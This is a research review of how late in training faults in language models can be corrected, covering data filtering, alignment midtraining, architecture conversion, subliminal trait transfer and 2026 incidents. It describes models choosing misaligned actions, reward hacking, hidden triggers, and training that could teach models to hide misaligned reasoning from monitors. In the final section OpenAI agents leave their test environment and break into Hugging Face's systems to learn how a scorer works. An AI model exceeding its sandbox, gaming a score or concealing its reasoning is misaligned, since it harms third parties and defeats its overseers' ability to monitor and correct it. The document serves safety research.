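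Pretraining's most durable effect is on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using harmless test questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to the researchers, this resistance was more than ten times what existing post-training methods achieved.

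They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special biology content, quickly undid it. The filtered models' scores didn't change. However, the filtered models could use the missing information if someone put it into the prompt, and circuit breaking was better at preventing that. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

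Even 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since one of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data is harder for an attacker to get than computing time, and note that their test material cost more than $200,000 to make. Their experiment is about tampering with openly released models. A developer that keeps its weights private has less to fear from such tampering, but its own later training could accidentally weaken a shallow safeguard.

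The same team examined models from Maini's project and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. This doesn't quite contradict Maini, whose mathematics training was not an attack and who also found that filtering alone backfires. But it does mean the success of *Deep Ignorance* doesn't extend to behaviour in general. O'Brien's team suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can keep it out of the model. A propensity, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can acquire it in many ways. If so, repeating pretraining works much better against unwanted knowledge than against unwanted behaviour.

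### Late training that did change behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models become misaligned partly because their pretraining text is full of stories and essays about misaligned AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models whose pretraining text differed only in such material. They then tested the models on thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions, such as building a successor that shares the developers' goals or one that secretly shares the assistant's own.

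The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time when pretrained on ordinary text. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, as about 1% of the text, raised the rate to 51%, and adding the same amount about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%. The documents about good behavior also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios they weren't written to cover, where the documents about bad behavior had no effect.

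The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The early difference lasted. Even when the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good documents. But the safety examples in this post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, and few addressed deception or power-seeking. A developer trying to correct these tendencies would have used more relevant examples, so the 34% is a poor estimate of what later training can achieve.

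One result from Tice and colleagues goes against the idea that bad early influences persist. After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI was better than the ordinary model, though not as good as the model that had read the good documents. They suggest that seeing more of an undesirable behaviour early on may make it easier to target in post-training. This would fit the findings of Maini and Sam that models trained only on safe text were less safe.

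Their experiment on timing is the most relevant to late changes. They took the finished ordinary base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A model that had received such documents throughout pretraining, with about ten times as much synthetic text, did so 13.2% of the time. The late version got nearly all of the benefit from one billion extra tokens, a very small amount compared with the 550 billion used to train the original base model. Its average score on general ability tests fell by about two percentage points, compared with about four for the early version.

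Half a billion tokens at the end of training did almost as much as several billion spread throughout. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the compression argument, in which influence depends on volume alone. Ji's theorem may still describe correctly how a model forgets, but it does not account for timing, which evidently makes a large difference.

However, Tice's team found that the method did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the kind that Anthropic had produced through reward hacking. They still consider later measures such as inoculation prompting the best defence against it. Pretraining may nevertheless affect how far the misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes an artificial world with simple tasks, in which the researchers could control all of the pretraining data.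 They pretrained a model for 15,000 steps, aligned it for 3,000, and then trained it to behave in a misaligned way in one narrow area. On the harder tasks, the misalignment spread to other areas only if the pretraining data had included the misaligned way of doing the task. The researchers say that testing this with real language at a meaningful scale would take far too much computing power.

The effects of training late in a base model's development don't always last, either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with 12 to 110 billion weights, the largest in any of these comparisons of training stages. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. In mid-training, they trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules, even when this costs more. They then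 fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. So far this agrees with earlier work by Li and colleagues, which found that mid-training can determine which of two possible motives a model learns from ambiguous examples.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured profit. The model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. When a model mid-trained on profit instead had 2% of its examples favour the charter, its rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. In chat, the charter models trained with and without the replacements looked much the same. Both could explain the rules and said they preferred rules to profit. As in Anthropic's experiment, talking to the model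 did not reveal how it would act in practice.

Rules that the model had only read about also had a weak effect on its behavior. In another experiment, the fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Mid-training raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight model. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed the mid-training examples of dispatchers following those two clauses and left only descriptions.

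Reinforcement learning removed most of the effect. In a separate model with 26 billion weights, mid-training increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit. This seriously limits the more hopeful results, because frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning and Tice's post-training didn't include any.

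Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't justify confidence in alignment mid-training as a solution to the hardest problems, though they add that companies may have better versions of it. Synthetic documents had also disappointed O'Brien's team, which gave its models deliberately false biology texts near the end of pretraining, hoping to repeat Anthropic's earlier success at changing a model's beliefs. The texts did not improve on filtering, and they often raised the models' scores on the knowledge the texts were meant to suppress.

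The charter experiment poses a problem for both sides of the argument about late changes. A few late examples overrode a vast amount of earlier text, so the model was not stuck with its early motives. But a developer that makes a late correction has to be careful with all later training, since a small error in the next batch of examples could reverse the correction without changing how the model talks about itself.

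### How deep a change each fault needs

The experiments support quite different depths of change for different faults. The table gives the shallowest remedy that worked for each.

| Fault | Remedy | Depth | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on agentic tasks after safety training on chat | Safety training that includes agentic tasks (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | 2 | Developers have to know which situations they missed |
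| Broad misalignment that began with reward hacking | Return to a checkpoint from before the cheating, then prevent it or use inoculation prompting (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | 1 and 2 | They need a checkpoint that is early enough |
| A general tendency to choose misaligned actions | About a billion more tokens for the base model, then new post-training (Tice and colleagues) | 3, plus further training of the base model | Reinforcement learning may weaken the effect |
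| Refusals that fade after harmless training | Safety material during pretraining (Maini and colleagues; Sam and colleagues) | 5 | Nobody has compared it with an equally large late dose |
| Dangerous knowledge that others could restore | Filtering the pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 5 | The model can still use information in its prompt |
| A hidden trigger | None of the standard methods worked (Hubinger and colleagues) | Unknown | Researchers planted the trigger themselves |

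The clearest reason to repeat pretraining is to remove dangerous knowledge. The case for repeating it to stop refusals from fading is weaker, because the evidence comes from small models and Qi's team made refusals more durable with fine-tuning alone. Misaligned behaviour matters most to MIRI's argument, and the remedies that worked for it built on the base model's existing weights. Tice's remedy adds new documents to the base model before post-training. If the fault turns up only after post-training, developers have to repeat that stage, but the K2 Team needed only about two weeks for it.

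These experiments all compared ways of training standard language models, so they could not have shown that fixing a fault required a new architecture or a start on different principles. If all such models share a fault that no training removes, the experiments would not show that a different kind of system lacks it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about a model that pretends to be aligned to protect its goals, the danger that Taylor and colleagues described in 2016. Tice and colleagues suggest that a base model with good tendencies might be less likely to form such goals early in post-training, but they didn't test this, and their 6.9-billion-weight models were not capable enough for the behaviour to arise. Developers don't yet know whether a change at depth 2 would correct this fault, or whether they would have to return to a checkpoint from before the model acquired the goal.

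## Which parts of a trained model can be replaced without starting again?

Several developers have changed a language model's architecture after most of its training was over. In this process, called conversion, they kept the weights that still fitted, put in new parts, and continued training until the altered model performed nearly as well as the original. This is the strongest technical evidence against the claim that late changes are impractical, because architecture is one of the first things a developer settles.

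Most of these conversions replace attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the tokens before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computation: a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The other main component of each layer, which processes each token separately, can stay as it is.

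### How a conversion works

Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Qwen3, a family of openly released transformers, into hybrids. Three-quarters of the attention layers gave way to recurrent layers, which read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Recurrent layers are much cheaper on long texts but worse at recalling details, which is why the team kept some attention. The procedure went as follows:

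1. They copied weights. An attention layer has four weight matrices, and all four have a place in a recurrent layer. Parts of the new layer with no counterpart in the old one started from standard initial values.
2. They trained each recurrent layer separately to produce the same output as the attention layer it might replace, and froze the rest of the network meanwhile.
3. They chose which attention layers to keep. They swapped in one recurrent layer at a time and measured how much the model lost in recall and in common-sense reasoning. Layers whose removal hurt recall a lot and reasoning little scored highest, and the top quarter stayed.
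4. They assembled the hybrid and trained it on 1 billion tokens to give the same next-token probabilities as the original model.
5. They fine-tuned it on longer texts for another billion tokens.

The whole conversion took 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's pretraining data. The hybrids performed comparably to the originals and did better on long texts.

Earlier conversion methods needed far more training data, between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens according to Chen and colleagues. They say that the resulting models often became much worse at long texts, even though the conversion was meant to help with long texts, and that converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. They also warn that their own procedure may weaken behaviour that the original model learned in alignment training, in which case a developer would have to repeat some post-training.

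Copying the weights also only partly prepares the new layer. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) calls conversion "still brittle" because the old attention weights don't determine how quickly the new layer's memory should fade or what the layer should write to it. If the values that control this are badly chosen, the model spends much of its training correcting them. In the paper's experiments, estimating these values from the original model's attention patterns reduced the number of tokens needed to reach the same level of recovery by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

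### DeepSeek's change of attention

The Chinese developer DeepSeek carried out a much larger conversion, described in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek claims that the finished model performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5, so the conversion is evidence about models close to the frontier of their time.

DeepSeek started from a base checkpoint of the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, and made one change to the architecture, adding a small component called the indexer. The indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the tokens it would otherwise use. If *L* is the length of the text and *k* the number of tokens selected, the main attention's computation falls from the order of *L*² to *L* × *k*. The indexer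 still compares every pair of tokens, but with much less computation than the main attention would need.

A new indexer would choose tokens almost at random, and the model would lose information it needed. DeepSeek therefore began with a warm-up in which the main attention still covered every token. It froze all the other weights and trained the indexer to predict how the existing attention was distributed across tokens. This took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences, each about 128,000 tokens long, or 2.1 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained all the weights together for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences of the same length, or 943.7 billion tokens.

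The two stages add up to 945.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek's published figure for the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, the first model in this line, is 14.8 trillion, which gives:

945.8 billion ÷ 14,800 billion ≈ 6.4%

Almost all of this training went on adapting the old weights to the new attention. The warm-up used only 0.014% as many tokens as pretraining. The conversion probably took more than 6.4% of the computing power used for pretraining, because attention takes more computation per token in long sequences. It also involved more training than Tice's team used to pretrain a whole model. DeepSeek then had to post-train the converted base model, and it puts its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The change at depth 4 therefore also required a change at depth 3, and together they probably cost at least a sixth as much as the original pretraining. That is expensive,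 but a developer that has already paid for pretraining can plausibly afford it.

To check for losses, DeepSeek gave an experimental converted model the same kind of post-training as V3.1-Terminus and compared the two. It found no substantial drop on standard benchmarks. The two models' ratings were also close on ChatbotArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and the converted model scored four points higher on an independent test with long texts. These checks covered capability and popularity. Because DeepSeek did the post-training afresh, we can't tell from them whether the conversion would have preserved the old model's safety training.

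Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, has used a similar method. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), selection is fragile at the start of training because the attention pattern is still changing rapidly, and a short warm-up with full attention helps. MiniMax uses the same warm-up to convert existing full-attention models.

### From left-to-right writing to diffusion

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many of them at once, using the words on both sides. Researchers at Ant Group and several universities have converted models of 16 and 100 billion weights from the first kind to the second, which changes both the training objective and the way attention works.

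Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLaDA2.0* that abruptly switching the objective often makes training unstable and severely damages what the model learned in pretraining. To avoid this, they divided the text into blocks. The model fills in the blanks within a block together, but still produces the blocks from left to right. With blocks of one token, this is ordinary left-to-right writing, so the existing model already fits the scheme. They then raised the block size in steps, from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, which made the whole text a single block. After training at that size for a long time, they reduced it again, to 32 for example, because small blocks are faster in use.

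Bie and colleagues claim "superior performance and efficiency" for the converted models. They also say that diffusion models trained from scratch had at most 8 billion weights and still lagged behind the best ordinary models, while earlier conversions had reached only 30 billion. Conversion therefore did more than save compute, since it produced a larger diffusion language model than any they cite that was trained from scratch.

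Keeping the old model's knowledge takes deliberate effort. Bie and colleagues cite an earlier conversion, RND1, whose developers had to restrict changes to some layers to stop the model from forgetting facts. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) uses a stricter method that keeps the new model's internal representations close to the old model's throughout the conversion.

The switch also made some post-training methods unusable in their existing form. Standard reinforcement learning and preference training both rely on the probability the model assigns to a complete answer, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Bie's team had to base preference training on a different quantity, and they describe post-training for such models as a young field. This would be a serious drawback for a developer making a late change for safety, because the tools for correcting the new model would be less mature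 than those for the old one.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Several years earlier, OpenAI had faced the same choice between altering a network and starting again. Its system OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It learned by reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against itself, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept changing the system during those ten months.

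The developers of OpenAI Five had several reasons to change it during training. They found better ways to train the network, they gradually gave it more of the game to play, and the game's publisher released new versions with different rules. Training from scratch after each change would have been too slow and expensive, so they developed a way to continue training the existing model, which they called surgery. They performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many that failed. The last change of game version came eight days before the match against OG.

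The basic technique was to enlarge the network without changing what it did. Suppose one layer turns an input *x* into *y* = *W*₁*x* + *B*₁, and the next turns *y* into *z* = *W*₂*y* + *B*₂. To add units to *y*, the team gave the new units random incoming weights but made the next layer ignore them:

*Ŵ*₂ = [*W*₂ 0]

The new units have no effect at first, so *z* doesn't change. Training can then change the zeros if the new units are useful. The team added new kinds of information about the game in the same way.

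After some changes, the new network couldn't match the old one exactly. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, which increased the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. Because the memory feeds back into itself, setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units identical forever. The team instead used random values small enough not to harm the network's play.

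Adding new actions caused a different problem. When the team first let the network control "buyback", in which a player pays to bring a dead character back into the game, the network used it badly, then changed its whole strategy to suit games in which every player used it badly. To avoid this, the team introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raised the share.

Removing parts of the network was harder than adding them, because most operations that deleted weights would have changed the network's behaviour. The team therefore left obsolete inputs in place and set them to constants. This is discouraging for someone who wants to remove a dangerous component from a system late in development.

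After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final design and the final version of the game. The training took about two months.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2018 to April 2019 | May to July 2019 |
| Design | Changed more than twenty times | Final design from the start |
| Compute for updating the weights, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the match against OG | 150 ± 5 |
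| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun needed about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and became the better player. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Surgery had saved time, since Berner's team estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But it had also left OpenAI Five stuck at a lower skill level than a network trained from scratch could reach.

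These results suggest that a second attempt can take far fewer resources than the first, because the developers no longer have to search for the design. This is encouraging for a team that discovers late that an early decision was wrong, provided it knows the right one. Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have run Rerun at the beginning, because its design consisted of lessons from the previous ten months. A team that wants to rebuild a system on safer principles it hasn't yet worked out would still have to find the design, as OpenAI did in June 2018.

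The saving of four-fifths probably doesn't carry over to today's frontier models either. OpenAI did much of its exploring inside one long, expensive run. The K2 Team explored in small experiments beforehand, so its main run already resembled Rerun, and repeating that run would take about as much compute as the first time. The compute figures also leave out the machines that played the training games, and Berner's team advise treating OpenAI Five's total with "a large grain of salt".

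### Preserving what a network has learned, and altering it

All of these changes are cheap for the same reason, which is that the developers wanted the new network to behave like the old one. OpenAI made this the definition of a successful operation when the inputs and the environment stayed the same. If π is the old network's way of choosing actions and π̂ the new one's, then for every observation *o*:

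π̂(*o*) = π(*o*)

Chen's team trained their hybrids to match the original model's predictions. DeepSeek trained its indexer to imitate the old attention. In each case the developers could get the right answer for any input by running the old network, so they had as much training material as they wanted and could easily measure whether they had succeeded.

A change made for safety usually can't work like this. If the old model deceives its users in certain situations, a perfect conversion will produce a new model that does the same. The developers want the new model to match the old one on chemistry and programming but to differ wherever the fault appears. The old model's outputs can't be used as examples of correct behaviour in those situations, and, as with fine-tuning, the developers may not know which situations they are.

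Conversion could help with one kind of safety change, changes to how a system computes. Some of the repairs on Soares's list are of this kind, such as making a system's internal processing easier to monitor. If researchers found a component that was easier to inspect and could do the same work as an existing one, these experiments suggest that a developer could install it late. But the component would have to stay easy to inspect after learning to imitate the one it replaced, and none of the conversions described here aimed for that.

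Changing what a network knows can take much more training than changing its structure. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained small models to suppress part of their knowledge, such as one of two languages. To make the removal harder to reverse, they then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model. They gave the new network as many training steps as the original had in pretraining. They chose this number to make a fair comparison, so fewer steps might have been enough, but it is far more than the 0.01% that Chen's team needed to keep everything the network knew.

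### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Developers can try to keep an old model's abilities and leave its faults behind by distilling it (the teacher) into a new model (the student). Even if they delete any bad outputs before the student learns from them, the student may still pick up the teacher's faults. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

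Worse traits can be passed on in the same way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that a student model could inherit misalignment from data that contains no misaligned outputs, so a filter would have nothing to remove.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. A training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's then also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. According to Blank and colleagues, the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which leaves faint traces in the numbers it generates. A student built on the same model learns to predict those numbers by acquiring the same shift. In a different model, the traces don't correspond to owls.

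This suggests that a developer could avoid the problem by using a student with a different base model, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found transfer only when they trained a small add-on to the network (LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. Transfer also weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt in testing differed from the one in training, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method gave meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex trait, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

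By October 2026 some of these limits looked less firm. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments with small models and found some transfer in every combination they tried. Contrary to Nief's result, they also found transfer when they trained all the weights of one model. The table gives the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical increase among those students.

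| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in the animal's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
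| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for models with 160 million weights. Using a different base model gives much better protection than using the same one, but the protection isn't complete. All these models are very small and their preferences are harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly a frontier model would pass on a dangerous trait.

A study with larger models and more realistic data is more worrying. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of its objectives. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only the correct answers and used them to train students from other model families. In test scenarios, the student managed some operation and had to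 choose between its objective and people's welfare. An 8-billion-weight Granite student avoided harm 52% of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher, but only 28% after learning from the other.

The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, where the Granite students hardly differed. It also didn't extend reliably to refusing harmful requests. But the effect was hard to remove. Preference training made the students more careful, but it didn't close the gap between a student of the harm-accepting teacher and a student of the unmodified Qwen3. Supervised safety fine-tuning made the students less careful.

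Tang and Yen reduced the transfer by leaving out the roughly 2% of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different words. This closed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for a Qwen2.5 student. But to find these positions, they needed a second version of the teacher with the opposite tendency, and a developer that already had a safe version of its model could use that as the teacher instead.

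Conversion makes it easier for the new model to inherit traits from the old one, because it starts with most of the old model's weights and, in Chen's method, also learns to reproduce its predictions. Ordinary post-training can create the same conditions. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models from a single base checkpoint and used their outputs to train the final model from that same checkpoint. A trait that one specialist picked up in reinforcement learning might therefore reach the final model through data that looked harmless.

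Even pretraining again (depth 5) may not fully remove the old model's faults if the developer uses that model to write or score the new model's training data. Fresh starting weights should reduce the transfer, but Tang and Yen's student models had different base models and still changed. To be safer, the developer would have to repair the old model before using its outputs, or do without them and lose much of what makes a second attempt cheap.

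## What did developers do in 2026 when they found faults during training?

In most experiments on later training, researchers planted the fault themselves, so they knew what it was and could choose when to correct it. OpenAI and Anthropic had neither advantage when they found several faults in their frontier models in 2026. They usually kept the model and changed a reward, a training environment or a security measure. In some cases they left the affected model as it was and corrected the fault only in later models.

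### A verbal habit that reached the next model

The best-documented fault was harmless. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came from an optional ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy", whose prompt asked for playful language. One reward in reinforcement learning was meant to encourage this style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

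The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI blames a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made mentions of the creatures more common, developers reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then mentioned them even more readily. Investigators found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Unlike the preference for owls in the subliminal learning experiments, this trait was visible in the data, so a filter could find it once someone knew which words to look for.

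OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the model's launch, but this didn't seem alarming. OpenAI only looked seriously for the cause after GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, which is a change at depth 2.

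GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. The instruction didn't change the weights, so for GPT-5.5 this fix doesn't reach even the first depth. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins.

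The goblin habit was too minor to justify repeating weeks of training, so the case shows little about what OpenAI could have done. OpenAI took about four months after the first clear sign to find the cause, and in the meantime it started training another model on data that carried the fault. Such a delay would matter more if the habit were dangerous.

### Anthropic's three-day rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, which was a change at depth 1. Anthropic described the episode in a risk report, and Zvi Mowshowitz calls the cause "a rather bad alignment mistake". Anthropic presumably also corrected the mistake before resuming, which would add a change at depth 2.

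Discarding three days of training removes a fault only if the fault entered during those three days, so Anthropic must have noticed the fault quickly, while it still had a recent checkpoint from before the mistake. Under those conditions, a late change requires little retraining, even for a very capable model. The same model had another, much older fault that a rollback of a few days could not have removed.

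### Grading the reasoning by accident

In reinforcement learning, another language model, called a grader, often scores a model's work. Developers who want to monitor a model's chain of thought try to hide it from the grader, because otherwise the reward may come to depend on what the reasoning says. A model that writes down its plan to cheat then gets a lower reward than one that cheats without mentioning it. Training therefore favours unmentioned cheating, which people can't detect by monitoring the reasoning.

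Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic made this mistake more than once. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this.

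By the time Anthropic reported the 8% error, it could not easily change much. The error affected only part of the mix of environments (computer use, office tasks and a small set of scientific and technical tasks), according to a passage that a reader quotes under Redwood's post. If Anthropic used those environments throughout reinforcement learning, the last unaffected checkpoint came before that stage, and Anthropic would have had to redo most of post-training (depth 3) to be sure of removing the effect. Redwood's account mentions no retraining of any of the three models. Correcting the environments protects only models that Anthropic trains afterwards.

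Preventing the error would have been much cheaper. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work, and that a reliable process for checking environments before use would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of them are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is:

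0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

That is about a 1 in 4,000 chance. The same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. To catch errors like that one, Redwood proposes an automated test that alters only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Redwood admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

Redwood judged Anthropic's processes inadequate for the rate of progress the company expects, but it doubted that these errors had caused most of the damage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He thinks the main cause is that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, so rewards for a good answer shape the reasoning too. If he is right, repeating the affected training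 without the errors would not have fixed the larger problem.

In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes an automated system that OpenAI built to detect reward that depended on the models' reasoning, and ran on past training. The system found the error in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. In the worst-affected models, the error occurred in under 3.8% of samples. It did not affect GPT-5.5.

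All the affected models were already public. OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading the chain of thought and said it was improving its internal processes. These steps again left the released models unchanged.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant to measure the effect of accidentally grading its chain of thought, and found that the model's monitorability score was unaffected. OpenAI didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning model. The company was evidently able to repeat a released model's training to answer a question, at least for the Instant model.

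Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The rest comes from rare behaviour that an average score can't register. Suppose that a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowers the score only in those. OpenAI had used the faulty grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so the share of all episodes in which the model would be penalised for an admission is:

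0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 episodes in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as large, which looks like an error. Even this small share might matter because frontier models go through so much reinforcement learning. The model could learn to leave out its most alarming thoughts while its reasoning stayed informative about everything else. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the grading had made the models suppress signs of misaligned goals.

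OpenAI responded to this kind of worry with experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. It wanted to see the same experiments with rare admissions of bad intent, because these might respond to training at a different speed.

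The reviewer also expected faults to be hard to fix in future models that learn from "earlier, flawed models", since OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones. The grading error was not present in GPT-5.5's own training, but the model could still have picked up less candid reasoning from a predecessor. Tang and Yen found similar transfer between much smaller models.

### The runs that OpenAI paused

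In July 2026, several OpenAI models left the test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also attacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside the test environment.

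The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in August and judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI therefore had both a weakness in its test environment and a fault in the models, which went far outside their task for the sake of a score.

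The environment was easier to change because it lies outside the weights. OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined these workloads one at a time and restarted those it considered safe, sometimes after further changes. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued meanwhile, partly to gather evidence about the models' behaviour before the large run.

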